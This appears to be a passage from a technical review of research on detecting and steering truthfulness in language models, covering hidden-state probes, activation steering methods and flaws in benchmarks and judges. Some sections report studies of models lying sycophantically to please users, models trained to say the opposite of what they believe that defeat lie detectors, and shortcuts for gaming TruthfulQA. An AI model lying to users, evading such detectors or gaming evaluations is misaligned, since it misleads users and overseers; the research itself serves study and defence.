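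The probe should use the answer's correctness to judge whether "True" or "False" fits, but it could use the answer's length instead. If it predicted that "True" fits short answers and "False" fits long ones, it would still be right 70% of the time. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their main probe, a small neural network, might be doing this. A linear probe can't combine two separate features in this way, because it only adds up their contributions. Its scores are therefore better evidence that the model itself computes whether the word fits.

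Every probe was trained only on TriviaQA, then tested on HaluEval and PopQA. The models wrote their own answers to HaluEval's questions, so the probes couldn't rely on ChatGPT's style in the wrong answers that HaluEval supplies. Each cell gives the AUROC of the four-class network, then that of the usual two-class network.

| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
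| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

The four-class network scored 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, and beat the two-class network in five of the six transfer tests. With Gemma and Llama, the two-class network did better on TriviaQA and worse elsewhere, as expected if it had learned shortcuts specific to TriviaQA. Qwen's results are less informative because its two-class network was already much worse on TriviaQA.

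It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the four classes, because Bhandari and colleagues changed the token position along with the labels. They read the four-class probe at the added word and the two-class probe at the end of the answer. Reading "True" after an answer may lead the model to assess that answer, and Poulis and colleagues found that instructing a model to judge correctness could help probes transfer between factual tasks. The position clearly matters for some models. When Bhandari and colleagues applied the four-class network to the end of the answer, without the added word, it reached 0.70 for Gemma but was close to chance for the other two. Reading a two-class probe at the added word would help separate the effect of the labels from that of the position.

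The two methods also used different test sets. For Llama on PopQA, the four-class test covered about 700 answers and the two-class test nearly 2,900. PopQA's questions often contain ambiguous names, and Llama asked for clarification in 22% of its responses. The automatic matching labeled these as wrong answers, although they aren't hallucinations.

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a general signal exists and that both surface cues and overly simple probes hide it. They are right about the general signal in a limited sense. The linear method that did best in training, which corrects the difference of means for covariance, also transferred, scoring 0.63 to 0.70 on HaluEval and 0.56 to 0.66 on PopQA. But all three datasets consist of short factual questions, and Orgad and colleagues had already found transfer between datasets that test this skill. A test on maths or summaries would better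 show whether the signal is general.

The case for more complex probes is weaker. The network usually beat the linear probes, but it may have done so by combining the added word with surface cues. For Qwen on PopQA, a difference-of-means probe scored 0.67 and the network 0.57. Another experiment suggests that one direction isn't enough. When the researchers compressed Gemma's hidden states to 16 directions, a network kept 72% of its above-chance score on TriviaQA but had no significant signal on PopQA. With 256 directions, it kept all of its PopQA performance.

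### General and specific truth directions

A probe can fail to transfer even if the model has a general truth direction, because the probe's training data may lead it to a different direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models have many truth directions, including some that work for nearly every kind of truth, some that work for several kinds, and some that work for only one. A probe trained on a single kind of truth may find a mixture of these directions.

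The experiments used linear probes, mainly on the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B, and covered five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction (such as who carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethics. They also included three existing tests of deception, one of them on insider trading, and two new ones built for the study.

One new test covers sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. The researchers asked the model science and maths questions, then asked them again as a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Some of these switches may not be lies, since an expert's opinion is a reason to reconsider.

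In the other new test, the researchers told the model to pretend to be dishonest. They counted true statements as lies because the user would expect false ones. This label is also debatable, because a detector of factual errors shouldn't flag a true statement.

Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four and on most of the existing deception tests. On the two new tests, they scored about 0.55. A probe trained on the pretend-dishonest test scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it often ranked true statements below false ones. A probe trained on all of these datasets together did well on each of them.

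Ying and colleagues take this last result as proof that general directions exist. A single direction can separate the examples in every test, but the model may not represent truth in general. Suppose hidden states had two numbers, and true facts raised only the first by 4, while honest answers to a pushy user raised only the second by 4. A probe along (1, 0) would separate true facts from false ones but miss sycophancy. A probe along (1, 1) would separate both by 4, although the two kinds of truth change different numbers. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility. A stronger test would train a probe on all but one kind of lie and test it on the one left out.

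There is more direct evidence for directions specific to one kind of truth. After removing the directions that worked for all or several kinds, the researchers could still find directions that worked for one kind and were close to chance on the others. Further training also seems to affect how separate these kinds are. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A detector developed on a base model could therefore miss more of these lies in the chat model made from it.

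Probes can also fail on other kinds of lie that were not in their training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. They used 8,916 responses to test eight probes from earlier work, and many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when true and false answers came from the same character. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 31 open-weight models that were prompted to lie, and found that the detectors worked better on more capable models. But every detector based on hidden states or token probabilities did much worse on 13 other models, which had learned in training to say the opposite of what they believed.

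### What an AUROC of 0.7 means in use

Bhandari and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of roughly 0.7 on HaluEval. The number of false alarms from such a detector depends on how common hallucinations are and where the user sets the cut-off.

Suppose a model gives 100 hallucinated answers and 900 correct ones, and the detector's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of the same width. The table shows the false alarms at three cut-offs, with a better detector for comparison.

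| Hallucinations caught (of 100) | False alarms at AUROC 0.7 | Share of those warnings that are right | False alarms at AUROC 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 51 | 28% | 4 |
| 50 | 206 | 20% | 31 |
| 80 | 486 | 14% | 149 |

To catch half of the hallucinations, the weaker detector has to flag 256 answers, and only one in five of those warnings is correct. That is better than flagging answers at random, where one in ten would be correct. The detector might be good enough for choosing which answers a program should check against a search engine, but users who saw the warnings would probably learn to ignore them.

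The same detector's warnings are right much more often where hallucinations are common. If half of the 1,000 answers were wrong, as could happen with questions about obscure people, it would catch 250 of the 500 hallucinations and raise about 115 false alarms, so more than two thirds of its warnings would be right.

These figures hold only if the user sets the cut-off correctly, which normally takes labelled examples of the new data. A cut-off taken from the training data can let through many more errors than intended, as it did when Azaria and Mitchell tested their probe on OPT-6.7b's own sentences.

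## Can changing the hidden states make answers more truthful?

Researchers have raised models' TruthfulQA scores by 20 points or more by changing hidden states during generation, without retraining. The clearest gains come from base models and early chat models such as Alpaca and Vicuna. Results on newer chat models conflict, and part of a model's improvement can come from avoiding the question. The best-known method is Inference-Time Intervention, which Li, Patel and colleagues tested on LLaMA-7B and on Alpaca and Vicuna, which were built from it.

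### Choosing the attention heads

Li and colleagues paired every TruthfulQA question with each of its true and false reference answers, which gave 5,918 pairs. They ran LLaMA-7B on each pair and recorded the output of each of its 1,024 attention heads at the last token. Then they trained a separate linear probe for each head on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

For many heads, the probe did no better than chance. The probe on the best head, the 18th in layer 14, was 83.3% accurate. A single probe on all the heads together reached 84.4%, so a linear probe could get almost as much information from that one head as from the whole set. Picking the best of 1,024 probes inflates the 83.3% figure, but with almost 1,200 test pairs the effect should be a few points at most.

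Li and colleagues report a 40-point gap between the probe's accuracy and LLaMA-7B's own, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because the tasks differ. The probe only has to label a supplied answer as true or false, and labelling every answer false would be right about 56% of the time. The model has to write a true answer itself, which LLaMA-7B did for about 32% of the questions. That is 52 points below the best probe's accuracy, so it is unclear which measure of the model's accuracy gives a gap of 40.

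### Adding a truth direction at each token

The intervention changes only the K heads whose probes were most accurate. For each of these heads, Li and colleagues use the difference of means between true and false answers as the truth direction, θ. They also measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along this direction. While the model writes an answer, they replace each selected head's output x with

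x + α × σ × θ,

where θ has a length of 1 and α sets the strength. The layer then adds the result to the running sum as usual. The same shift applies at every new token until the answer ends.

Suppose a head produced only two numbers, (0.3, −0.2), with θ = (0.6, 0.8) and σ = 0.1. At α = 15, the shift is 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2), and the new output is (1.2, 1.0).

Li and colleagues tried various settings on 81 questions and chose K = 48 and α = 15, which shifts each selected head by 15 standard deviations. If a head's outputs for true and false answers follow bell curves of the same width, a probe accuracy of 83.3% means the two averages are only about two standard deviations apart. The intervention therefore pushes these heads far outside their normal range. The model probably still writes sensible text because the other 95% of its heads receive no direct shift. When Li and colleagues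 shifted every head instead, the best strength was 5, and the "true and informative" score rose from 30.5% to only 35.4%, compared with 42.3% for selected heads.

The direction also matters. In the same experiment on LLaMA-7B, random directions gave 31.2%, CCS directions 33.4%, the probes' own weights 34.8%, and the difference of means 42.3%. This fits Marks and Tegmark's results on Llama 2, where the difference of means also had the larger effect. The result for random directions also makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of these heads would improve the answers.

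Because the shift never changes, developers can add it to the model's weights, and the edited model runs about as fast as the original.

### How much did it help?

The gains for the two chat models were large. Li and colleagues found the heads and directions on one half of TruthfulQA, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They judged the answers using two versions of GPT-3 trained for that purpose.

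| Model | True and informative | True | Multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 32.7% | 27.8% |
| Alpaca with intervention | 65.1% | 66.6% | 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Vicuna with intervention | 74.0% | 88.6% | 38.9% |

These results required labelled answers to about 400 questions from the benchmark itself. In another experiment, on LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues used only 5% of the questions, about 40, and compared the intervention with other ways of using the same data.

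| Method | True and informative | Multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.1% | 24.2% |
| Intervention | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Few-shot prompting with intervention | 51.4% | 32.5% |

Few-shot prompting, which puts example questions and answers before the new question, beat the intervention by 6 points and also works on closed models. Combining the two added only another 1.9 points.

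The intervention also barely changed LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice score, which was 25.9% with it and 25.7% without, so it affected what the model wrote much more than how the model ranked the reference answers by probability. It may have made the model write more cautiously without making the myths less probable, though Li and colleagues didn't test this. Alpaca's and Vicuna's multiple-choice scores rose by 4 to 6 points, with about ten times as much data.

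Li and colleagues tested whether the effect was specific to TruthfulQA by applying the same directions to three other benchmarks. LLaMA-7B's score rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of one false answer written by GPT-4. Guessing would score 50%, and a model can give the correct answer the higher probability without being able to produce it. The gains are encouraging, but the model might not write fewer false answers to these questions.

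The intervention made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. By Li and colleagues' figures, Vicuna's perplexity roughly doubled, from about 14 to 29, and Alpaca's rose from 13 to 19, though they describe these increases as relatively low.

### The trade-off with "I have no comment"

Since TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, a model can raise its truthfulness score by declining to answer. As Li and colleagues increased the strength of the intervention, LLaMA-7B gave this reply more often, and its true and informative score rose and then fell.

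Vicuna's results show the same trade-off. The intervention raised its truthfulness by 33 points but its combined score by only 22.5. If the combined score is the share of answers that are both true and informative, true but uninformative answers rose from about 4% to 15% of Vicuna's total, but only from 0.2% to 1.5% of Alpaca's, so they explain very little of Alpaca's gain in truthfulness.

Li and colleagues let users choose how strongly to change the hidden states. Someone who mainly wants to avoid falsehoods can choose a stronger change and accept more non-answers.

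### Representation engineering and DoLA

Representation engineering, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2023, also adds vectors to a model's internal states. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as computing these vectors from pairs of prompts. One prompt might ask for an honest answer and the other for a dishonest one. Many researchers now use the term for steering in general. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) implemented the method by shifting the output of every attention block and every multilayer perceptron, whereas Inference-Time Intervention shifts only a few attention heads.

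DoLA, by Chuang, Xie and colleagues, changes how the software picks the next token and leaves the hidden states as they are. It computes token scores from an earlier layer as well as the last one, and favours tokens whose probability rises between the two. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. At the earlier layer, "Sydney" has a probability of 0.30 and "Canberra" 0.05, and at the last layer they have 0.40 and 0.35. Ordinary decoding would pick "Sydney". DoLA would pick "Canberra", because its probability has grown sevenfold while that of "Sydney" has grown by only a third. The method could help if later layers contribute more factual knowledge and earlier ones mainly reflect common associations.

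DoLA raised LLaMA-7B's true and informative score from 26.9% to 40.8%, according to *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026).

### Do the methods help newer chat models?

Sun, an independent researcher, tested whether such gains carry over to chat models with much more training than Alpaca or Vicuna. Sun first published the study in June 2026 and later added more judge models. The main judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated 61.1% of the answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chat version of Llama 3 8B, as both truthful and informative, and 76.1% of those from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

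Sun tried 15 methods in total. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each compared with greedy decoding on the same questions.

| Method | Questions | Greedy | With method | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference-Time Intervention, best of 4 strengths | 100 | 58.0% | 56.0% | −2.0 |
| DoLA, best of 7 layer settings | 200 | 61.0% | 60.0% | −1.0 |
| TRACE-LD | 817 | 61.1% | 59.1% | −2.0 |
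| Random sampling at low temperature | 817 | 61.1% | 62.1% | +1.0 |
| Self-critique | 817 | 61.1% | 64.1% | +3.1 |
| Prompt for step-by-step reasoning | 200 | 61.0% | 73.0% | +12.0 |

Sun trained a small network, TRACE-LD, to adjust the model's token scores. In self-critique, the model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it.

The intervention lowered the score by 2 points, a net difference of two questions out of 100, which could easily be chance. On the first 100 questions, TRACE-LD's change had a 95% confidence interval from −13.0 to +5.0 points, and the unmodified model scored 58%, 59% and 61% in three runs. If the intervention's uncertainty is similar, a gain like Alpaca's 33 points is very unlikely with these settings, but a gain of a few points is still possible.

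Sun also used much weaker interventions than Li and colleagues, testing strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, while the original work settled on 15. A strength of 1 did best, but 100 questions are too few to rank the four. This test doesn't show that the original method fails on Llama 3.

The evidence on DoLA is somewhat better. Sun used twice as many questions, and all seven layer settings scored between 58.0% and 60.0%, below greedy decoding. However, Sun tested all seven on the same questions, so they could all be low by chance. Sun also had to reimplement DoLA because the official code doesn't support Llama 3.

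Contrastive decoding, another method in the study, chooses tokens using differences between models' probability distributions. It showed the same trade-off as Inference-Time Intervention. As Sun increased the weight on contrastive decoding from 0.1 to 2.0, the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, while truthfulness stayed between 84% and 93% with no clear trend.

Changing the prompt helped more than changing the model's internal computation, as in Li and colleagues' experiment on LLaMA-7B. The model scored 80.2% on all 817 questions when another prompt told it to act as a fact-checker. Sun left this prompt out of the main comparison because it asks the model to examine common beliefs, which is what TruthfulQA tests.

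### The same answers with a different judge

For the extended version, Sun gave the stored self-critique answers to two more judges, Qwen-235B and GPT-6 Astra, with the same grading instructions.

| Judge | First answers | Revised answers | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.1% | 64.1% | +3.1 |
| Qwen-235B | 50.9% | 53.6% | +2.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4% | 35.5% | −3.9 |

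Whether self-critique appears to help or harm therefore depends on the judge. The judges' scores differed mainly on revisions that had more words than the first answer. On these 408 revisions, the change was +7.1 points with Llama as the judge, +4.2 with Qwen and −7.4 with GPT-6 Astra. When the revision had fewer words, no judge's scores showed a clear difference.

Sun's set-up encouraged long revisions by allowing 256 tokens for the revision but only 128 for the first answer, and 595 of the 817 first answers stopped mid-sentence. Under the grading rules, a single false claim makes an answer untruthful, so a longer answer gives a strict judge more to object to. Sun offers this as a possible explanation. Without human labels, we can't tell which judge is right about these answers.

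The 61.1% starting score also depends on the judge. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 39.4% of the same answers, so newer chat models may have more to gain from steering than the higher score suggests. Sun didn't give the new judges the answers from Inference-Time Intervention or DoLA, so the small losses for those methods might also depend on the judge.

### A method that adjusts the shift

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, April 2026) reported large gains on newer models two months before Sun's study. Its method, A-LQR, measures how far the hidden state already lies along the truth direction and then corrects the difference from a target, whereas Inference-Time Intervention adds the same shift whatever the model is computing.

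At each layer, it adds

u = (β − v · z) × K v,

where z is the hidden state at the last token, v is the difference-of-means direction scaled to a length of 1, and β is the target. K is a matrix here, not the number of heads. If K left v unchanged and the target were 6, a hidden state at 2 would get a shift of 4 along v, and one at 5 would get a shift of 1.

The matrix K accounts for what later layers do to the shift. Skifstad and colleagues found that a linear function approximates each layer reasonably well, so they could use the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool from control engineering that balances closeness to the target against the size of the changes. They compute K once, before the model answers any questions.

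The table gives the true and informative scores, along with MMLU scores as a check for damage to other abilities.

| Model | No steering | Inference-Time Intervention | A-LQR | MMLU before and after A-LQR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.2% | 45.8% | 58.0% | 29.6%, 29.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.6% | 47.5% | 67.8% | 51.9%, 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.6% | 43.9% | 60.6% | 67.8%, 65.4% |
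| Llama 3 8B | 46.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% | 64.7%, 65.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.5% | 40.1% | 63.8% | 71.7%, 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 53.2% | 57.0% | 76.3% | 78.8%, 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55.3% | 53.2% | 84.7% | 82.8%, 75.4% |

A-LQR raised the scores of all seven models by at least 17 points. Inference-Time Intervention raised the scores of four models by 2 to 7 points and slightly lowered those of the other three.

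A-LQR made Llama 3 8B more truthful without making it much more evasive. With steering, 96.7% of its answers were informative, compared with 97.4% before. The share fell to 90.1% with Inference-Time Intervention. But A-LQR lowered the MMLU scores of the two largest Qwen models by about 7 points. It also slowed Llama 3 8B from about 47 tokens per second to 34 on an RTX 4090.

### How far do these results conflict?

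Sun's results conflict less with those of Skifstad and colleagues than they seem to, because the experiments differ in several ways that could each affect the outcome.

Skifstad and colleagues apparently used base models for this test, since they label models as "Instruct" versions only in a separate experiment. Sun used a chat model. Steering might correct some of the same errors that chat training corrects, so it would improve a chat model less. The two starting scores, 46.2% and 61.1%, aren't comparable because they come from different judges, so they can't be used as evidence for this. Skifstad and colleagues used two judges based on Llama 2 7B and trained for TruthfulQA.

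A more serious concern is that Skifstad and colleagues computed their steering directions from TruthfulQA's own true and false answers, then tested the models on TruthfulQA questions, and they don't describe setting any questions aside for testing. One direction per layer can't store the answers to hundreds of questions. But like the direction in Armstrong and colleagues' study, each direction could reflect the wording of TruthfulQA's true answers, and the judges might reward that wording.

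In Sun's experiments, a version of TRACE-LD trained on data that included some of the test questions gained 7.5 points, while the version trained on other data lost 2.0. The overlap between training and test data may explain this gap, but the two runs also differed in other ways, and a smaller experiment with a simpler adapter showed no benefit from overlap.

Sun did not test A-LQR. Inference-Time Intervention is the only method that both studies tested on Llama 3 8B, and the score rose by 7.0 points in one study and fell by 2.0 in the other. Both results could be right even without the difference between base and chat models, because Sun's test used a small sample and low intervention strengths. Neither study tested A-LQR or a full-strength intervention on a recent chat model, using all the questions and directions derived from other data.

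*Steer2Edit* comes closest to such a test. Sun, Yan and colleagues worked with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same chat model as in Sun's study, and kept separate TruthfulQA questions for evaluation. They use steering vectors to decide which weights to change, and the edited model then runs normally. For each attention head and each neuron in the multilayer perceptrons, they compute g, the cosine similarity between its average output and the truth vector. The strength of the edit is

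sign(g) × max(|g| − t, 0) / s,

where t is a threshold and s limits the size of the edits. With both at 0.06, a head with g = 0.10 gets an edit of +0.67, one with −0.10 gets −0.67, and one with 0.03 stays the same. Positive edits strengthen the part's contribution along the truth vector, and negative edits weaken it. The edits for truthfulness were mostly in a small number of attention heads, which fits Li and colleagues' decision to shift only 48.

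The edited model gave the true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one on 53.1% of the held-out TruthfulQA questions, up from 40.3%. Its score on Expert-FACTOR, another hallucination test, rose from 41.5% to 54.2%. Its average accuracy on three unrelated tests fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. The vectors came from the model's own answers, which another model, QwQ-32B, had labelled as true or false. When Sun, Yan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 label the answers instead, the TruthfulQA score was 50.6% and the average on the three unrelated tests was 66.3%, so the gain didn't depend on one labelling model.

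This is good evidence that information from hidden states can still shift a newer chat model towards true answers on questions it wasn't tuned on. However, the test compares the probabilities of supplied answers, and the model doesn't write its own. On LLaMA-7B, Inference-Time Intervention improved the written answers but barely changed the probabilities, so improving one doesn't guarantee improving the other.

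## Do the benchmarks and judges measure truthfulness?

Common benchmarks and judges measure truthfulness only roughly. A simple classifier can identify most of TruthfulQA's true answers from their wording alone, automatic labeling often marks correct answers as hallucinations, and a judge model's verdict can depend on the order of the answers. These flaws matter most when a method gains only a few points, or when researchers train a probe on the flawed data.

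### Myths and inventions

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats myths, which is different from whether it makes things up. Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-3's answer to 1,241 × 123, which was 14812 instead of 152,643. GPT-3 hadn't learned to multiply, and it probably didn't copy its answer from anywhere.

Lin and colleagues expected larger models to make fewer errors of this kind but to repeat more myths, because they predict human text better. In their tests, the largest models were generally the least truthful. To check whether odd phrasing was the cause, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. The larger models did better on those questions.

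A TruthfulQA score is therefore weak evidence about how often a model invents a journal article or a date, as Becker and colleagues' results on biographies also suggest. Lin and colleagues warn that the benchmark doesn't cover long answers or extended conversations.

Larger models no longer do worse on TruthfulQA. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, reports that the highest scores now often come from the most capable models. Chat models still score well above base models of similar general ability, so post-training probably makes models less likely to repeat myths. But a difference in score between two chat models may mostly reflect capability.

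### Passing the test without the questions

The original multiple-choice version pairs one true answer with several false ones. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that two simple rules could in theory pick the true answer 79.6% of the time without the question. (TurnTrout is the user name of Alex Turner, who did the work with Mark Kurzeja.)

The first rule is to eliminate any answer that would make another answer true as well. For example, one question is what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and the options include smoking weed and smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing and only one option can be right, so both are eliminated. The second rule is to pick the answer least like the others. When Turner and Kurzeja had a language model apply the rules, it chose the correct answer about two thirds of the time, compared with 22% for guessing.

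The rules work only if a model sees all the options together. In Lin and colleagues' original scoring, the model sees one answer at a time, but many researchers now show it the whole list. Lin and colleagues therefore released a version with one true and one false answer per question. They argued that past results were probably valid because nearly all models scored higher on the new version, which suggested that the extra options hadn't helped them. The higher scores are limited evidence for this, since random guessing is right half the time on the new version and less than a quarter of the time on the old one.

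The new version has shortcuts too. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on half of the answer pairs without the questions. It then picked the true answer in 83% of the other pairs. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used a logistic regression on only six surface features, such as word count, number of negations and amount of hedging. It labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly. Negation was the most useful cue. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

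Some of these cues are hard to avoid, because the natural answer to a question about a myth is often "No". Their presence doesn't prove that chat models use them when they answer, but classifiers trained on TruthfulQA do seem to use them. Namjoo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on nine models' internal representations of the TruthfulQA answers, then tested the classifiers on 131 new questions about misconceptions, where the false answers were hedged or negated and the true ones were flat assertions. The classifier for Llama 3.2 3B picked the true answer only 26.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. On 131 ordinary factual questions, it was right 63.4% of the time.

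This is a serious problem for several findings in earlier sections. Aiersilan's TruthfulQA probes, Armstrong and colleagues' TruthfulQA direction, and the directions used in Inference-Time Intervention and A-LQR all came from TruthfulQA's reference answers, so they could reflect the same cues.

Namjoo and colleagues also released a cleaned subset of 476 pairs, on which the six features perform barely better than chance (AUROC 0.528). Training on this subset raised the Llama classifier's score on the trick questions to 45.0%, which is still worse than guessing, so the subset probably still contains other cues.

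HaluEval's question-answering data is far worse, because the same six features reach an AUROC of 0.973 on it. Its false answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for its true ones. Aiersilan's near-perfect scores on this data are therefore almost no evidence that the probes detected truth.

### Leaks into training data

TruthfulQA's questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so they can end up in pretraining data. The questions can also get into fine-tuning data through shared ChatGPT conversations, in which case the model learns ChatGPT's answer, whether or not it is true.

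A rough calculation suggests that leaked benchmark questions don't explain Vicuna's gain. Its stricter multiple-choice score rose from 0.22 to 0.32 after training on about 3,000 conversations. Even if the model got every leaked question right, about 105 of the 817 questions would have to have leaked to produce that gain (105/817 × (1 − 0.22) ≈ 0.10). That many would be surprising in so small a dataset, unless somebody pasted in a long list of them.

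Developers can also overfit a model to a benchmark without training on its questions. TruthfulQA notes that developers may target its questions, or others inspired by them, during chat training. A model could then learn to reject the myths in the benchmark and still repeat others.

One way to test for this is to write new questions that could have been part of the original benchmark. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the new ones, its public score is probably inflated. In *Detecting Implicit Gaming through Retrospective Evaluation Sets*, Haimes, Philippon and colleagues wrote two such sets. Their preliminary results suggest that GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 on TruthfulQA was genuine.

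### Correct answers labelled as hallucinations

String matching, the simplest labelling method, counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. It can work well when each question has one short, unambiguous answer. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) compared these labels with human judgement and found more than 95% of the English ones correct.

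The grading method works badly when a model doesn't attempt an answer. On PopQA, for example, Llama 3.2 3B frequently asked for clarification, and these requests were counted as errors. Bhandari and colleagues found that such requests made up at most 1.35% of any model's TriviaQA responses, so a probe trained on TriviaQA has very few examples of them to learn from.

People can make the same mistake, and high agreement between raters doesn't help if they share a wrong rule. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two raters labelled the same 19 replies that asked for missing information, and both marked all 19 as incorrect. A later review of 468 replies changed 247 labels to "abstained".

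Matching can also accept wrong answers. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) notes that a short reference can match inside an unrelated word. If the right answer is "Iran", for example, an answer that mentions Tirana would pass. Strict matching can reject correct answers. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) describes a correct answer, "September 8, 2010", that failed because the reference was "8 September 2010".

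### How word overlap flatters detectors

Many studies of hallucination detectors have used a word-overlap score called ROUGE-L. Its usual form is

F1 = 2L / (n + m),

where n and m are the numbers of words in the answer and the reference, and L is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, not necessarily side by side. Researchers often count answers that score below 0.3 as hallucinations.

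If the reference answer is "dry ice", the wrong answer "wet ice" shares one word with it, scores 2/4 (0.5) and passes. A correct 12-word sentence that includes "dry ice" scores 4/14 (0.29) and fails.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested detectors on answers from the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with labels from both ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the average AUROC across three sets of factual questions. EigenScore and eRank both use hidden states.

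| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| EigenScore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| eRank | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

With ROUGE-L labels, eRank looks like the best detector for Llama, but with the judge's labels it is the worst of the four. The largest single drop was for perplexity with Mistral on Natural Questions, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower score, and the drop is 31% of the original score.

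Answer length explains much of the inflation. EigenScore correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Long answers get low ROUGE-L scores whether or not they are true, so a detector that mostly measures length appears to detect hallucinations. The gap shrank when the prompt included examples of the expected answer format, falling from 0.13 to 0.03 for eRank on Llama.

Human raters checked 200 of Mistral's answers and confirmed 74% of the hallucinations that the judge flagged, compared with 40% of those that ROUGE-L flagged. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both figures would probably be higher in a random sample.

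### False or merely unsupported?

A judge model may also apply the wrong definition of hallucination and flag a true answer because the reference doesn't support every detail.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared GPT-5.4's judgments of 900 answers with human labels for factual correctness, using Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When GPT-5.4 was asked whether the reference supported the answer, kappa was between 0.02 and 0.31, depending on which model had written the answers. When it was asked about factual errors instead, kappa was between 0.62 and 0.78. Two human raters reached 0.81.

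GPT-5.4 flagged 144 correct answers among Mistral's 300 with the first prompt and 40 with the second. Claude Opus 4.7 did fairly well even with the first prompt, scoring 0.69 to 0.74, so two strong judges can interpret the same instruction very differently.

Judges still grade more accurately when they have a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 grade maths answers, and its agreement with the true grades, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference, so for these questions the reference mattered more than the size of the judge.

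### What did "90% of ChatGPT's quality" mean?

In March 2023, LMSYS announced Vicuna-13B, claiming it had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The team had written 80 questions with GPT-4's help, ten in each of eight categories. For each question, they showed GPT-4 the answers from Vicuna and one other model, and asked it to score both out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail.

| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total |
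| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

Vicuna scored 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The Vicuna team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", but people who repeat the headline figure may leave that out.

The table shows that the percentage means little. Vicuna got 704 points when compared with Alpaca and 638 when compared with ChatGPT, a difference of 66 points, which is larger than its gap to ChatGPT. LLaMA, a base model, did poorly with 513 points, but that is still 74% of ChatGPT's total, which makes a percentage in the nineties less impressive.

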